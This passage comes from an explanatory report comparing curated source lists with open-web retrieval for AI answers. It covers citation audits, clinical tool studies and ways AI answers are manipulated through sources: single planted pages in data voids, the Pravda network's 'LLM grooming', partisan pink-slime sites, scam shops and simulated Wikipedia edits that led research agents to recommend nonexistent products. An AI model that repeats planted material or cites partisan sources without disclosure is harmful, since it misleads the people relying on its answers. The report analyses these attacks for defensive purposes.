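| Publishable with minor edits, among the same answers | 87% | 72% |

Web answers addressed far more of the questions than archive answers did. Reviewers saw both answers to 179 of the questions. Only the web answer addressed the question in 82 of these cases, and only the archive answer did in 8. Most of the archive's failures were statements that the archive didn't have enough information.

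If we count only answered questions, the archive's advantage in accuracy shrinks to 89% against 85%, a difference small enough to be chance. The comparison is also not quite fair, because the archive's answers covered a different and perhaps easier set of questions.

Web answers had clearly worse sources. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they examined, usually as untrustworthy. In their written comments, they most often complained that a page came from a partisan outlet, was an opinion piece, or was a secondary report cited when the original was available. These complaints are about the type of source, and an opinion column can still give the right date for a vote. That may be why worse sources did not lead to clearly less accurate answers.

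Reviewers considered 81% of web answers without a flagged source publishable after minor edits, but only 47% of those with one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they read in Icelandic or whether they stayed on topic, so someone who checks only the prose of an AI answer will miss many of the weak sources behind it.

Several features of the study limit what it can tell us about curation in general:

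- Because the archive stops in 2013, the experiment compared the web with a neglected collection.
- Reviewers could flag archive articles only as outdated, and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The archive's flag rate of 6% can't be compared with the web's 35%.
- Reviewers could see which answers came from the archive, because they had to open the links, and this may have influenced their judgement.
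- Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer. On those, reviewers agreed about factual accuracy 76% of the time, and on just six answers did two reviewers independently flag a source.

### How harmful must an inaccurate answer be?

The archive gave fewer inaccurate answers than the web, mostly because it gave fewer answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an inaccurate answer does. The archive answered 48.5% of questions, and 89% of those answers were accurate, so the expected result for 100 questions is about 43 accurate answers (48.5 × 0.89).

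| Per 100 questions | Accurate | Inaccurate | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 43 | 5 | 52 |
| Web | 78 | 14 | 8 |

Suppose an accurate answer is worth 1, an inaccurate one costs c, and an unanswered question counts as zero. Before rounding, the archive's total is 43.2 − 5.3c and the web's is 77.8 − 13.7c. The archive is better if

c > (77.8 − 43.2)/(13.7 − 5.3) ≈ 4.1.

Choosing the archive avoids about 8 inaccurate answers but loses about 35 accurate ones. That is worthwhile only if an inaccurate answer does more than about four times as much harm as an accurate one does good.

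The figure rises if the small difference in accuracy was chance. If both modes are equally accurate when they answer, with accuracy a, the extra answers from the web are also right with probability a, and the condition becomes

c > a/(1 − a).

With a = 0.87, roughly the average of the two modes, the harm from an inaccurate answer would have to be nearly seven times the benefit of an accurate one.

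The threshold also depends on how we treat unanswered questions. When the archive failed to answer, its reply acknowledged the failure 87% of the time, while the web mode's replies almost never did. The web mode's failures included two technical breakdowns and several replies to a slightly different question. If a reply that misses the question without acknowledging it does as much harm as an inaccurate one, the archive has 12 harmful replies per 100 questions and the web has 22, and the threshold drops to about 3.4. But people also lose something when they get no answer. If that loss is a fifth of the value of an accurate answer, the original threshold of 4.1 rises to just over 5.

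An inaccurate answer about a drug dose could easily do more harm than seven accurate ones do good. That probably isn't true of a question about how the EU manages fisheries, so most readers asking one would be better off with the web. The university might still prefer the archive, because its reputation suffers even from errors that do its readers little harm.

This trade-off didn't arise in the neurology experiment, because its two sites covered the subject of every question. The case for a vetted collection is therefore strongest in fields where a few publishers cover most of what people ask about, and weakest for ongoing political debates.

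### A list that the model mostly ignored

The web mode's prompt listed preferred sites, including those of EU institutions, Icelandic government bodies and reputable news outlets. To test the list's effect, Einarsson and colleagues asked the system the 287 questions twice more, once with the full prompt and once without its instructions on choosing sources.

Listed sites received 21% of the model's 1,183 citations when it had the list, compared with 12% of 1,330 without it. Even with the list, most citations went to other sites. Some of those pages may have been trustworthy, since the test measured whether the model followed the list, not the quality of its sources.

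In the 287 web answers prepared for the main study, the system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the prompt test, it unexpectedly cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The model, questions and search tool were the same, but the researchers had changed the format in which the model listed its citations and had run the test a few days apart from the main study. If such small changes can have this effect, an audit of a system's sources may be out of date after a minor technical update.

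### Specialist medical tools against general models

Doctors can now choose between AI tools that search medical literature and general models that search the web. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), an early comparison, found that the specialist tool OpenEvidence gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of clinical questions, compared with 2–10% for general models. However, the reviewers could tell the systems apart by their format, and general models have improved greatly since.

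In the same study, ChatRWD, a system that carries out new comparative studies on demand, reached 58%. It was especially useful for novel questions, where OpenEvidence was limited by having little relevant literature to search. This gap resembles the Icelandic coverage problem, except that the missing articles did not exist anywhere.

Newer studies disagree about which kind of tool is better. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which doctors had written to specialists for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient, and the researchers checked which actions each system recommended or left out. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Four clinical tools that use RAG had lower rates than any of the 20 general and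 medical language models.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. Better sources could reduce these omissions, but so could designing a system to give fuller answers. Prompts that encouraged completeness raised the general models' scores and lowered those of the clinical tools. The clinical tools still scored higher as a group, but their lead can't all be due to their sources.

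Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, found the opposite in a study that Spichak (2026) describes in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and a tool from UpToDate, a medical reference service. Three AI models judged the answers to 500 questions from two public test sets. After peer reviewers objected that general models may have learned the answers to public questions in training, the team added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three of twelve physicians judged each answer to the added questions, without knowing which system had written it.

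OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the team of failing to disclose a conflict of interest. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the study. UpToDate complained that outsiders could not reproduce the sample because the team had published only some of the real questions.

Two weeks later, OpenEvidence did well in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. The general models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, could search the web. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost.

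| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +25 | +30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −2 | −14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2 | +4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21 | −19 |

When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the two about equal in the other 40%.

OpenEvidence's largest lead, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources, even though physicians in the main analysis read the answers without their citations. They must have judged the sources from the prose, for example by whether it named a guideline. A separate group who saw the citations gave broadly similar ratings. Length also mattered, since every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

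Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 people, and 1.2% of them finished the survey. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians who didn't already use it, and its lead in accuracy fell to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, a public test set.

Each side won on questions from its own users. OpenEvidence's users had asked most of the questions that Feng's team used, while the real queries in Oermann's study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Doctors may well take different problems to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician and a senior researcher on *First, do NOHARM*, told Spichak that OpenEvidence is good for looking up a drug dose, but that a general model is better for a second opinion on a tricky case.

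The choice of judges may explain some of the disagreement too. Both studies used HealthBench questions, but the general models did better when AI models judged the answers, and OpenEvidence did better when physicians did. Feng's team found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers as a judge. But they also found that AI judges usually agreed with physicians about which system was best, so biased judges can't be the whole explanation.

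On balance, the clinical tools have a modest advantage in this evidence, mainly because of the NOHARM results, which don't rely on either company's users. It is much less clear that vetted sources are the reason. The tools also differ from general models in their instructions, their ranking of papers and the layout of their answers, and Feng's team credits "substantial engineering and customization". Only the Perplexity experiment changed the sources and nothing else, and in it the two stronger models with a filter scored at least as well as OpenEvidence.

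### Do models abstain when their sources fall short?

In Iceland, 70% of the archive answers included a version of a stock disclaimer that the material was insufficient, compared with about 1% of the web answers. Some of those archive answers still gave useful partial information, so fewer than 70% of the questions went unanswered. This looks like good evidence that a closed collection makes a model more honest.

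But the archive prompt included an instruction to say so if the articles did not contain enough information, and the web prompt did not. In Mohammadi's pilot, a similar instruction almost eliminated unsupported claims without any change of sources. A fair test of whether the archive itself made the model more likely to abstain would use the same instruction in both modes.

A curated corpus may still make it easier for a model to abstain. When the corpus fails, it usually has nothing on the subject, and Setiawan's small models handled missing evidence far better than false evidence. The web nearly always has a page that seems to answer the question, so a model searching it has to recognise when that page isn't good enough.

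Even capable models are bad at judging when flawed sources mean they should refuse to answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving more than 30 models supporting text with various flaws. On tasks with several documents, refusal accuracy fell below 50% even for leading models. Some were too confident and others too cautious. Neither larger size nor longer reasoning improved the results. Training can improve the skill, however, so the failure isn't inherent to language models.

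If an inaccurate answer does four times as much harm as an accurate one does good, a system breaks even at an 80% chance of being right and should abstain below that. A model that could estimate this chance well could search the whole web and still abstain on the risky questions, which would remove much of the archive's advantage. Models that refuse correctly less than half the time are far from being able to do this.

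### Reputable sources, wrong citations

Vetting a source doesn't ensure that a model will cite it correctly. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) reports a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 established news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. Every excerpt was easy to trace, since an ordinary Google search for it returned the original article among the first three results.

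The AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version was wrong 37% of the time, and Grok 3 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages.

The chatbots also rarely expressed doubt or declined to answer. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies and never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception, declining more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok answered more questions correctly than the free ones but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often.

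Direct agreements between AI companies and publishers had at best an inconsistent effect on how accurately AI tools identified the publishers' content. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, has a content partnership with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it. *Time*, which has deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately.

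Few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect pages. But lack of access doesn't explain all the errors, because ten of the publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, and Gemini gave a completely correct reply only once.

Later audits used more typical questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of responses. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its responses, largely because of poor sourcing. The EBU noted some improvement since a BBC study earlier that year.

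The newest models mostly cite real, relevant pages, but the pages often don't support what the models write. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on writing research reports from web searches. Software matched each sentence to its citation and fetched the cited page. An AI judge then assessed whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence.

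| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A domain filter could do little about the last column. A filter that admitted only the county archive would stop a system from repeating the hobbyist's date for the Marrow Ferry bridge, but the system could still add a sentence about what the bridge cost and cite the archive's page, which doesn't mention the cost. A reader who trusts the archive might be less likely to check the citation.

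The figures in that column probably understate how accurate the citations are. The judge failed a claim if the page didn't mention it or if the evidence was uncertain, so some of the failed claims may be true. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it may not have been meant to cover. Other tests have produced higher scores. One, summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), found citation accuracy ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. But the same paper found that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated, a problem that tests of whether a page supports a claim can miss.

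Cited pages supported fewer of the models' claims when the models were allowed to search more. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their tools, from a maximum of 2 to a maximum of 150. The share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of cited pages were relevant. The researchers think the models had too much material to keep track of. However, longer reports may also have had more sentences per citation, which the study's scoring would penalise.

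If overload is the cause, a short source list could improve citations just by shortening the model's input, even if the listed sites were no better than the rest of the web. Testing this would require varying the number of pages and their quality separately.

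## How are AI answers manipulated through their sources?

Anyone can try to influence AI answers by publishing a page on the open web, and this works best on questions that few other pages address. A journalist did it in 2026 with 20 minutes' work. Propagandists, political groups and scammers also try it, but AI assistants resist them fairly well when reliable pages on the subject exist.

A curated source list keeps outsiders from adding their own sites, so they have to get their material onto a site already on the list. This is usually harder but can affect far more answers.

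### One page about hot dogs

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, got a tip that people were changing what AI assistants told others just by publishing posts on their own websites. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes testing this by publishing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic.

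The article ranked Germain first. He invented the contests and some of the competitors, while the others were real journalists who had given him permission. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews (the summaries Google puts above its search results) were repeating the claim. Claude did not repeat it.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for the topic of Germain's page, so the page had no competition. The test shows that a single page can be enough to manipulate an AI answer when nothing contradicts it, but it is weak evidence about questions that thousands of pages address.

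Claude's resistance in Germain's test is hard to interpret, because it may have judged the page well or simply missed it. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. The company invented a brand, published official answers to common questions about it, and planted false stories elsewhere. Some chatbots favored a fake investigation on Medium, a site where anyone can publish, over the official answers. ChatGPT mostly cited the official ones. Claude repeated nothing false, but only because it hadn't found any of the pages and kept replying that the brand didn't exist.

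### How a data void works

Germain's topic was a data void, a query with little authoritative material, so weak or planted pages dominate the results. Data voids matter because a search tool ranks pages mainly by how well they match the question, then passes the top few to the AI even if none of them is good.

Suppose the model reads k pages, and g reliable pages match the question better than any planted page does. Planted pages can then take at most k − g places, or none if g is at least k. If k = 5, they can take no places when g = 100, up to four when g = 1, and all five when g = 0. A reliability prior doesn't help if no reliable page addresses the question, because there is nothing to move up the ranking.

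In this simple model, planting pages beyond the fifth on the same question has no further effect. A propagandist who publishes millions of pages gains mainly by covering more questions.

Reliable publishers leave voids because they have no reason to deny a false story until it starts to spread. Anyone who asks before then whether a missile strike killed a group of NATO generals, for example, will find only the sites that published the claim. People can also create voids. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes how a false story with distinctive terms can saturate fringe websites and then reach the AI systems that summarise them.

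A void may last only a few days. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The tools may have done so partly because there was little reporting on such a new claim.

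Fact-checkers can help models reject false narratives that have little credible coverage. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers tested models on such narratives. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the models rejected a narrative 93% of the time if at least one certified fact-checker had addressed it, and 76% of the time otherwise. Some of that gap may exist because fact-checkers choose claims that are easier to disprove.

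### Has the Pravda network poisoned AI models?

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people seem to read it. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one Pravda site. Yet the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, many of them AI-generated, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network's main target was probably AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

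In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots, tested on 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread, repeated the stories in 33% of their answers (Meduza, 2025). NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites, so it benefits when people believe that chatbots choose their sources badly. Critics also dispute how neutral the ratings are.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions and had grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They also criticised its use of obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. NewsGuard defends its leading and hostile questions by saying that some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe, and others to produce propaganda.

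In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
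| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's test | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims from pro-Kremlin sites | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile? | 160 | 20 |

Chatbots cited Pravda sites only on narrow questions, as the data-void explanation predicts. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have made the sites turn up in answers to all kinds of questions.

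This is good evidence about citations but weaker evidence about false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot, which made 28 of the 34 citations, rarely supported the false claims. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the false answers must therefore have another cause, such as other weak pages or the models' training. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models made some of them up.

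The two sides also define grooming differently. In NewsGuard's report, the term covers false claims that reach a chatbot through either its training data or its search engine. Alyukov and colleagues use it only for claims that arrive through training data. If a chatbot's search finds a Pravda page in a data void, that counts as successful grooming by NewsGuard's definition but not by theirs.

Developers need to know whether a false claim reached an answer through search results or through the model's training. A domain filter can keep a site out of search results immediately, but it doesn't remove what the model has already learned from that site.

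Citations do little to reveal manipulation through training data, because a model can repeat a falsehood it learned in training without citing anything. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers often use for training. This suggests that such manipulation is possible, but developers filter these archives, so the presence of the pages doesn't establish that they changed any answers.

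Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network deliberately targets voids, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that republishes millions of articles will fill some voids without targeting them. Their test used only 13 different questions, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

### Chatbots did better than search engines on foreign propaganda

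In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a comparison of six chatbots and four search engines. NPR asked them 30 questions that NewsGuard's researchers had written, based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

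The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed 18 times out of 120, or 15%, even under a lenient rule that counted a failure only if every relevant link on the first page gave false information.

AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them, but their quality varied by search engine. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Microsoft replied that its AI responses are grounded in search results, but that doesn't help when the search results are the problem.

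Google objected that the questions were rare. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday searches, though rare questions are also the easiest to manipulate. The chatbots also made sourcing errors. Meta AI credited a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine.

These failure rates are far below those in NewsGuard's regular audits of chatbots, which include questions written to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of responses with false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions that chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard findings quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Among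 the questions they answered, the 2024 rate of false claims was 26% (0.18/0.69). About half of the rise therefore came from answering more questions, assuming that the questions chatbots used to decline were no harder than the rest.

In a similar test in 2026, NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik in support of a false figure. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

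### Partisan sites that pose as local newspapers

For an audit published in September 2026, NewsGuard chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning websites that present themselves as independent local news outlets, which journalists call "pink slime" sites. NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that these partisan sites had covered before the US midterm elections. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes these results from an article that NewsGuard's analysts wrote for *Politico*.

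| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

With 24 answers per chatbot, one answer changes the result by about four percentage points, so most of the gaps between neighbours in the table could be chance. The questions also came from the partisan sites' own coverage, which made those sites likely to match. An ordinary voter's questions would probably lead to them less often. The neurology test of domain filters drew its questions the same way, but there it favoured good sources.

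The audit measured citations, not errors, and a partisan article can still be accurate. More worryingly, only one answer mentioned that a site it cited was partisan, which readers could hardly have guessed from the sites' names. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives two examples from Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media runs *The Alaska Independent*, whose web address dates only from May 2026, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind *The Alaska Navigator*. The article also says that NewsGuard charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

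Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts think the difference may have more to do with how often the sites publish than with political bias in the chatbots, because the left-leaning sites had posted far more. If so, a partisan group can gain citations just by publishing more.

One person can manipulate chatbots' answers by using AI tools to build a site that they cite. *The Washington Post* tested chatbots on election questions and found that ChatGPT cited a site called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes these figures and says that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, controls the site and built it with AI to influence chatbots. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but frequently linked to the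 Ballot Brief in the *Post*'s second round of tests.

### Fake and abandoned shops

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in September 2026 and released the results in November. It asked them where to buy the products of 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad, and what their regional websites were. It collected 6,795 answers over two rounds. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

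Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits or had an abandoned web address. About 9% of all answers contained a risky site. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 57% of these answers recommended the site, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Roughly one in 20 of all answers therefore recommended a risky site.

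Data voids seem to explain much of the pattern. Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, which have fewer pages about them. They appeared in 16% of answers to questions about regional shops, some of which didn't exist. But chatbots sometimes invented a regional shop, which is an error rather than manipulation. Perplexity also called an unrelated site the official shop of Stüssy, a clothing brand, and vouched for its goods.

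The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. Another retailer, Next, absorbed it, so it no longer had an official website, but people kept looking for its shoes and bags. Futurism reports that scammers set up copies of the old site and ChatGPT recommended them.

Podqi has a commercial interest in these results. It used prepared questions, so nobody knows how many real shoppers lost money. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between the two September rounds. The companies may have fixed some of the problem, but results can also vary this much for other reasons, as the Icelandic system's changing use of RÚV showed.

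### How a listed site can carry bad material

A carefully compiled source list would have kept out Germain's page, the Ballot Brief and the fake shops. But the compilers approve sites, and the people who run a site don't write everything on it.

Many sites publish pages by third parties, such as users' posts or paid articles. In its test, Ahrefs posted the fake investigation on Medium. A domain filter that allowed Medium because a few experts write there would also have let the investigation through.

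Spammers could also buy the expired domains of sites on an AI source list, as they did with DMOZ. Podqi treated abandoned addresses as risky because a chatbot may recommend one that a scammer later buys. A hacker can get the same benefit by changing a page on a trusted site, without waiting for its domain to expire. There is little public evidence that anyone has hacked a trusted site to change AI answers, so this risk remains mostly theoretical.

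Propaganda in openly edited sources is better documented. The Finnish company CheckFirst and DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia and in Community Notes, the context that X users add to posts. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that people often cited the network as a source on both, and that these links had increased exponentially since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

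The links alone don't show whether propagandists added them or editors mistook Pravda for an ordinary news service, but the effect on an AI system is similar. Like the careless links that weaken TrustRank, these links let a bad page benefit from a good one's reputation. A system that searched only Wikipedia would never open the Pravda page, but it could repeat a sentence that an editor had based on that page, citing Wikipedia as the source.

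AI agents that write research reports often rely on a handful of Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a whole topic, however the user phrases the question, according to research described by Indicator, a publication about online deception. When the researchers simulated a short addition to one of those pages, the agents recommended products and investments that didn't exist. Because the addition was simulated, Wikipedia's editors had no chance to remove it. On the real site, they might have deleted it within minutes, or left it for months if few people watched the page.

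Finally, people can put commercial pressure on whoever keeps the list. Yahoo's directory openly charged an annual fee, and Topix's many listings in DMOZ may have resulted from hidden commercial pressure. A place on a widely used AI source list could be worth more than a directory listing, because it could bring citations in millions of answers. There is no well-documented case of anyone buying such a place, so this danger is so far an extrapolation from directories.

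Impostors can also exploit a list of approved source types, such as "research organisations". Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank. The Israeli government had paid an advertising firm nearly $1 million through subcontracts to create it. The site published half a million words in nine days, including 73 reports in two days, none with a named author. Under the priors that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon proposed, a system that mistook the site for a real think tank would have given it twice the weight of an unknown source.

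### Cost, reach and detection

| Attempt | Cost | Reach | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germain's article | 20 minutes | A question that almost nobody asks | Opening the link |
| The Ballot Brief | One man's work with AI tools | 22% of ChatGPT's and 75% of Copilot's election answers in the *Post*'s tests | Looking up who runs the site |
| Pravda network | Unknown, for 3.6 million articles in a year | Citations mostly on narrow questions | Its size |
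| Fake think tank | Nearly $1 million | Unknown | The pace of publication and lack of authors |
| Addition to a Wikipedia page | A few minutes, if editors leave it alone | Potentially most questions on a topic | The page's public edit history |
| Takeover of a listed site | The price of the domain, or the skill to hack it | Every AI system that relies on the site | A change of owner or an unexplained edit |

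On the open web, the success of an attempt to manipulate AI answers seems to depend less on money than on whether reliable pages already answer the question. The cheapest open-web attempts in the table include two of the most successful.

A curated list gives an attacker fewer targets but makes each one more valuable. If controlling all of a system's answers on a subject is worth V to an attacker, and the system relies equally on n sites, then controlling one site is worth V/n. If the developer cuts the number of sites from 2,000 to 20, each remaining site becomes 100 times as valuable to attack.

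The developer can also guard each site better. With a budget of B for checking n sites, it can spend B/n on each, which also rises 100-fold. If the cost of taking over a site rises in proportion to spending on checks, the two effects cancel out, and each site is as tempting a target as before. A list that many companies share would be more tempting still, because V would include all of their answers.

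The main security benefit of a closed list is that it prevents the easiest kind of attack, which is adding a new site. Germain did this with ChatGPT and didn't have to take over any of the sites it already used.

Successful attacks on a list may be harder for readers to detect. If a hacker changed the Marrow Ferry bridge's date on the county archive's page, a reader who followed the citation would find the false date on a government site and probably stop checking. The developer can detect such changes more easily because it can keep copies of pages from 20 sites and have someone review important changes, which would be impossible for the whole web.

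Open-web retrieval doesn't necessarily spread the risk over many sites, either. The research agents in the simulation could have used far more pages but relied on a few from Reddit and Wikipedia. Those pages were as valuable to an attacker as entries on a short source list, but no developer had chosen them or was checking them for changes.

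## What does curation cost in coverage, upkeep and access?

A short source list is easier to guard than the open web, but it leaves more questions unanswered. People have to keep checking the sites on it, and the AI system has to be able to read them. Access has become a serious problem, because reputable publishers forbid AI companies to crawl their sites far more often than misinformation sites do.

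Other drawbacks of curation are smaller than they look. Software can discard most of a web crawl, and the remaining pages can still support good answers, at least to exam questions. It can also be hundreds of times cheaper to rate sites than to review answers.

### What falls outside a list first

Curators sensibly start with the sites that answer the most questions. Each further site takes about as much work to vet but answers fewer. Search results show how quickly that number falls. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, collected Google results pages for 129,057 American search terms. In the five weeks to 26 July 2026, about 78,000 sites that blocked no AI crawlers reached the top ten on at least one of 47,505 pages. Two thirds of them reached it on only one page, and fewer than 1,000 on 20 or more.

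A list of those 1,000 sites would be useful, but it would omit tens of thousands that were each among the best results for one query. Some omissions wouldn't matter, because a listed site often has the same information. For a rare question, such as when the Marrow Ferry bridge opened, there may be no substitute.

Organisations that rate news sites cover only thousands of them. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, studied 8,082 domains rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores publishers on factual reporting and political slant. Even if all of these appeared in Liu's full sample of 202,335 sites, they would make up only 4% of it. The sample also includes sites such as fueleconomy.gov and cheese.com, which a rater of news publishers has no reason to cover, even though people ask AI systems about cars and cheese.

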